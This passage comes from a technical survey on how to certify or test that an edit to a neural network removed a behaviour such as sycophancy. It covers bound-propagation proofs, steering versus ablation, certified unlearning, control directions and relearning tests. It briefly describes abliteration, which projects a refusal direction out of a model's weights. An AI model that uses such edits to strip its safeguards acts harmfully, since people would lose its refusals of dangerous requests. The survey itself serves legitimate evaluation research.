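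The largest network tested was a standard two-layer transformer with a width of 64. Bound propagation allowed all 448 numbers in its input embeddings to vary at once, about nine times as many as the exact solver could handle. It proved that the removal of skill A held for changes of up to 0.0091. A gradient-based search found a counterexample at 0.03, so the largest change the removal can withstand lies between these two figures. The two claims about preserving skill B were proved for changes of up to 0.0079 and 0.0098, and attacks succeeded at 0.05 and 0.1.

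The researchers could not find a separate set of heads and neurons for skill A in this transformer. They removed the skill by blocking attention at particular positions, which changes the computation but not the weights. The result shows that bound propagation can handle a standard architecture, but it doesn't certify a weight projection in one.

### Ablation, steering and collateral damage

Uddin and colleagues also compare ablation with steering in networks that have one hidden layer. Let zⱼ be the input to neuron j before its ReLU and wⱼ the neuron's weight into some output. If steering subtracts s from the input of every neuron in a set C, then

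steered output = ablated output + Σ wⱼρ(zⱼ − s), summed over C.

Once the dose s is at least as large as every zⱼ can be, the sum is zero and the two edits are identical. Below that point some of the neurons' effect remains, and a developer who finds that one dose works can't assume that larger ones will. Suppose three neurons have inputs of 1, 2 and 3, their weights are 4, −4 and 2, and the ablated output is −1. Without steering the output is 1, so the skill is present. A dose of 1 gives −1 and removes the skill, a dose of 2 gives 1 and brings it back, and a dose of 3 gives −1 and removes it again.

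The theorem also predicts damage to skill B. When steering adds s times a fixed vector to the hidden layer, g_B changes by s times a number that depends on the input. That number is the sum, over the active neurons, of the vector's entry for each neuron times the neuron's weight into g_B. The formula holds until s is large enough to switch a neuron on or off. If none of the steered neurons feed g_B, steering does not affect skill B at any value of s.

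In one small network, steering with a difference of means reduced skill B's certified radius from 0.0996 to 0.0908 at a dose of 4 and to 0.0656 at a dose of 16. Larger doses broke skill B. Ablation left the radius at 0.0996.

Whether an edit does harm seems to depend on which neurons it affects, though the paper presents the difference as one between surgical edits and steering. Steering only the neurons for skill A also did no harm in the small networks, while ablation shrank skill B's radius in the transformer with simplified attention. Projecting a direction out of a language model's matrices may be more like steering with a difference of means, since it changes the input to every later neuron that depends on that direction. The theorem doesn't cover this case because its formulas apply only to networks with one hidden layer.

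### How far the proofs are from real models

Besides the size of the networks, the main obstacle to proving that an edit worked is that sycophancy and most harmful behaviour have no exact definition. By contrast, a computer can check whether a network has correctly added two numbers in modular arithmetic, or correctly decided whether a text has more opening than closing quotation marks.

In the standard transformer, the certified ball around a prompt also contains no other prompt, because replacing a single token moves the embedding by at least 2.94, about 324 times the certified radius of 0.0091. The certificate covers only small numerical disturbances to the embedding, which a user who can only type text can't produce. The exact certificates for the smaller transformer avoid this problem because they cover every sequence of tokens.

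### What other certificates promise

*BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) certifies how much an edited or rebuilt model differs from the original. The certificate records the largest error in each block on a list of prompts, along with digital fingerprints of the files, so that anyone can repeat the measurement.

A theorem bounds the total error using the error of each block. If a block's error is at most ε on every input, later blocks can multiply it by at most the product of their Lipschitz constants. The total error is at most the sum of these multiplied errors. With errors of 0.01 in each of two blocks and a constant of 3 for the second, the bound is 3 × 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.04. For five blocks of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, the calculated constants were between 160,000 and 600,000. If 21 later blocks each had a constant of 100,000, the bound would multiply an error in the first block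 by 10¹⁰⁵. The largest error observed was about 2.13. The theorem also needs limits that hold for every input, but the certificates contain limits measured on a few prompts.

Andric applied the system to an edit that scaled one MLP's output in TinyLlama to about a third. By a keyword count, the edited model refused 3 of 12 harmful requests, up from none, and still answered the harmless ones. The certificate shows that the final activations moved by at most about 42 on the prompts examined. A developer can't tell from this figure whether the model now refuses, so the certificate has to list the refusal counts separately, and those are ordinary test results.

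Certified unlearning provides a guarantee about training data. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025) compares the unlearning procedure with one that never used the forgotten data. Both are random, so each can produce a range of models. The guarantee is that no outcome is more than e^ε times as likely under one procedure as under the other, apart from a small allowance δ. The paper uses ε = 1, a factor of about 2.7, and δ = 0.00001. Its method fine-tunes the model on the remaining data while limiting the size of each update and adding random noise.

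They tested it on image classifiers with about 4,000 and 20,000 weights, and on the last layers of a larger network whose other layers had not been trained on the private data. The method took 10 passes through the data to reach 40% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, while retraining took 18. They warn that the method becomes harder to use as the number of weights grows. *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (2026) identifies a further difficulty with guarantees that must hold for any starting weights, including random ones. If a method with such a guarantee always produced an accurate model quickly, it would do so from random weights too, and retraining would be just as quick.

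Even a perfect guarantee of this kind would not show that a behaviour is gone, because a model that was never trained on a particular set of sycophantic conversations could still learn sycophancy from the rest of its data.

A model can also meet the guarantee and still keep traces of the forgotten examples. In *The Unseen Threat*, Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026) changed forgotten CIFAR-10 images very slightly. For more than 7% of the images, the unlearned model could still recognise altered versions that a retrained model could not. They describe such disagreement as inevitable, but their theorem gives only a weak reason to expect it, and the measurement is better evidence. The theorem assumes that the two models agree on at most half of all possible inputs, and with ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 the probability of disagreement it guarantees is at most about 3 in 100,000.

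Statistical certificates concern averages. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) requires a tester to state in advance which inputs and interventions the claim covers, then bounds the average of a score between 0 and 1. The bounds hold at all sample sizes simultaneously, so they remain valid even if the tester keeps checking the results and stops when they look good, which would make ordinary confidence intervals unreliable. The tester may also concentrate on interventions that seem likely to expose failures, provided the calculation gives them correspondingly less weight, but the inputs must still be drawn at random from the stated distribution.

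In GPT-2 Small, an early language model, restoring 13 attention heads recovered most of the model's ability to pick the right name in a sentence. Certifying an average recovery of at least 90% took 102 samples, and certifying 95% took 357. Such results apply only to the stated distribution. For example, one simplified image classifier matched the original 99% of the time when the test swapped each internal value with probability 0.1, but 69% of the time when the probability was 0.5.

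Asiaee tested explanations of models rather than weight edits, but a developer could use the same method to bound how often an edited assistant gives in to mistaken users. The method would suit random testing, which the impossibility theorem doesn't cover. But a surviving pocket of the old behaviour, like those in the trained networks, would have almost no effect on the average.

### Comparing an edit with random ones

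Without a proof, a developer can at least check that the chosen direction matters, usually by comparing it with a random direction of the same length. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) explains that this is a weak comparison because, in a space with thousands of dimensions, random directions are almost perpendicular to the chosen one. Beating them shows only that the chosen direction does more than unrelated ones.

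One study compared a steering vector meant to reduce sycophancy in Qwen3-14B with three kinds of control directions, using 320 of each kind. The researchers scaled every direction to disturb the model's predictions on unrelated text by about the same amount. The steering vector changed the model's preference between two answers by 4.23 on the study's scale.

| Control directions | Effect exceeded by 5% of controls | Controls with cosine of at least 0.5 to the real vector (%) |
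|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0.0 |
| Random within the eight main activation directions | 3.84 | 7.8 |
| Rebuilt from the same examples with random labels | 4.12 | 25.3 |

Luo and colleagues built the last kind of control by swapping the positive and negative examples in each pair with a probability of one half, then recomputing the difference of means. The swaps are meant to destroy the information in the labels, but if most pairs differ along roughly the same line, the new vector often lies close to that line, pointing one way or the other. Adding more pairs doesn't solve this. Four of the 320 controls had a larger effect than the real vector, and all four had a cosine above 0.8 with it. The real vector failed this comparison at the strict threshold they had set beforehand. They recommend reporting how closely the controls match the vector under test.

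The overlap would be a bigger problem for a projection edit. Projecting out v is the same as projecting out −v, so controls that point the opposite way are also poor ones. Random swaps are equally likely to give either sign, so roughly half of the controls in the last row would have a cosine of at least 0.5 or at most −0.5.

A control needs more than one random direction. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) found that a single random direction changed the outcome of a steering experiment by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at another. The intended directions had much larger effects, but a developer who assumed that random directions do nothing would have misjudged the size of those effects.

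### Testing outside the data used for the edit

An edit can also look good because the developer chose its settings on the test data. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, avoided this by choosing the layer and strength of run-time steering on one set of examples, then testing those fixed choices on another. Across 109 settings in four models, the average shift in the target behaviour was 0.125 on the first set and 0.124 on the second. The average shift was close to zero for three kinds of control direction. For controls with random labels, this is weaker evidence that the control had little effect, because shifts in opposite directions can cancel.

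General ability held up less well. Raj chose settings that seemed to lower scores by at most one percentage point on any of three standard tests. Of the 24 settings that met this limit and changed the model at all, only nine passed both the behaviour and ability checks on new data. With a limit of three points, 40 of 55 passed. The small samples explain some of the failures, because the checks required strong evidence that the loss was within the limit.

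The settings chosen under the three-point limit also reduced accuracy by an average of 10.2 points on school-level maths problems, which were not used to choose the settings. In open-ended answers, steering could raise or lower sycophancy as intended, but steering either towards or away from hallucination increased it.

*Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) tested weight edits on a task far from their target. Abliteration is a popular name for projecting a refusal direction out of a model's weights. The study compared published abliterated versions of a Gemma 4 model and a Qwen3 model with the originals, using 21,600 decisions about whether Polish shares would rise or fall. No model refused any of these questions, so fewer refusals could not explain any change in the answers.

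The edited Gemma model predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original, and the edited Qwen model 7.4 points more often. Gemma's stated confidence fell slightly, by 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1, while Qwen's rose by 0.109. The study did not test models with a random direction projected out, so it can't show whether removing the refusal direction caused the shift or whether any edit of similar size would have done the same.

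Other differences between two models can easily be mistaken for effects of an edit. In Fafuła's experiment, one edited model came with an outdated prompt template that garbled its instructions, and Fafuła had to repeat that part. An earlier pilot compared two models that had been compressed in different ways, and its main finding disappeared when the comparison used uncompressed weights. A developer should therefore check that both models receive exactly the same tokens and store their weights in the same format.

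### Trying to bring the behaviour back

The developer can also try to make the behaviour return by searching for prompts that trigger it, adding the deleted direction back into the residual stream as in Nadaf's reconstitution test, rounding the weights, or fine-tuning the model briefly. A poor score straight after an edit can be misleading. In one experiment by Koloskova and colleagues, noisy fine-tuning reduced an image classifier's accuracy almost to zero, but after about one pass of ordinary training it was more accurate than a classifier retrained from scratch, because much of what it had learned was still in the weights.

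Fine-tuning tests need a comparison, because any capable model can learn a behaviour from enough examples. Hsu and colleagues describe a measure from earlier work called re-learning time, which is how much training a model needs to learn the forgotten examples again. For the sycophantic assistant, the developer could take the edited model and a similar model that was never sycophantic, and train both on the same few flattering answers. If the edited model became sycophantic in far fewer steps, the edit probably suppressed the behaviour without removing what produces it. If both took equally long, that would be evidence of removal. This evidence would apply only to that kind of training, because Bakman and colleagues showed that a model's behaviour can depend sharply on which update comes next.
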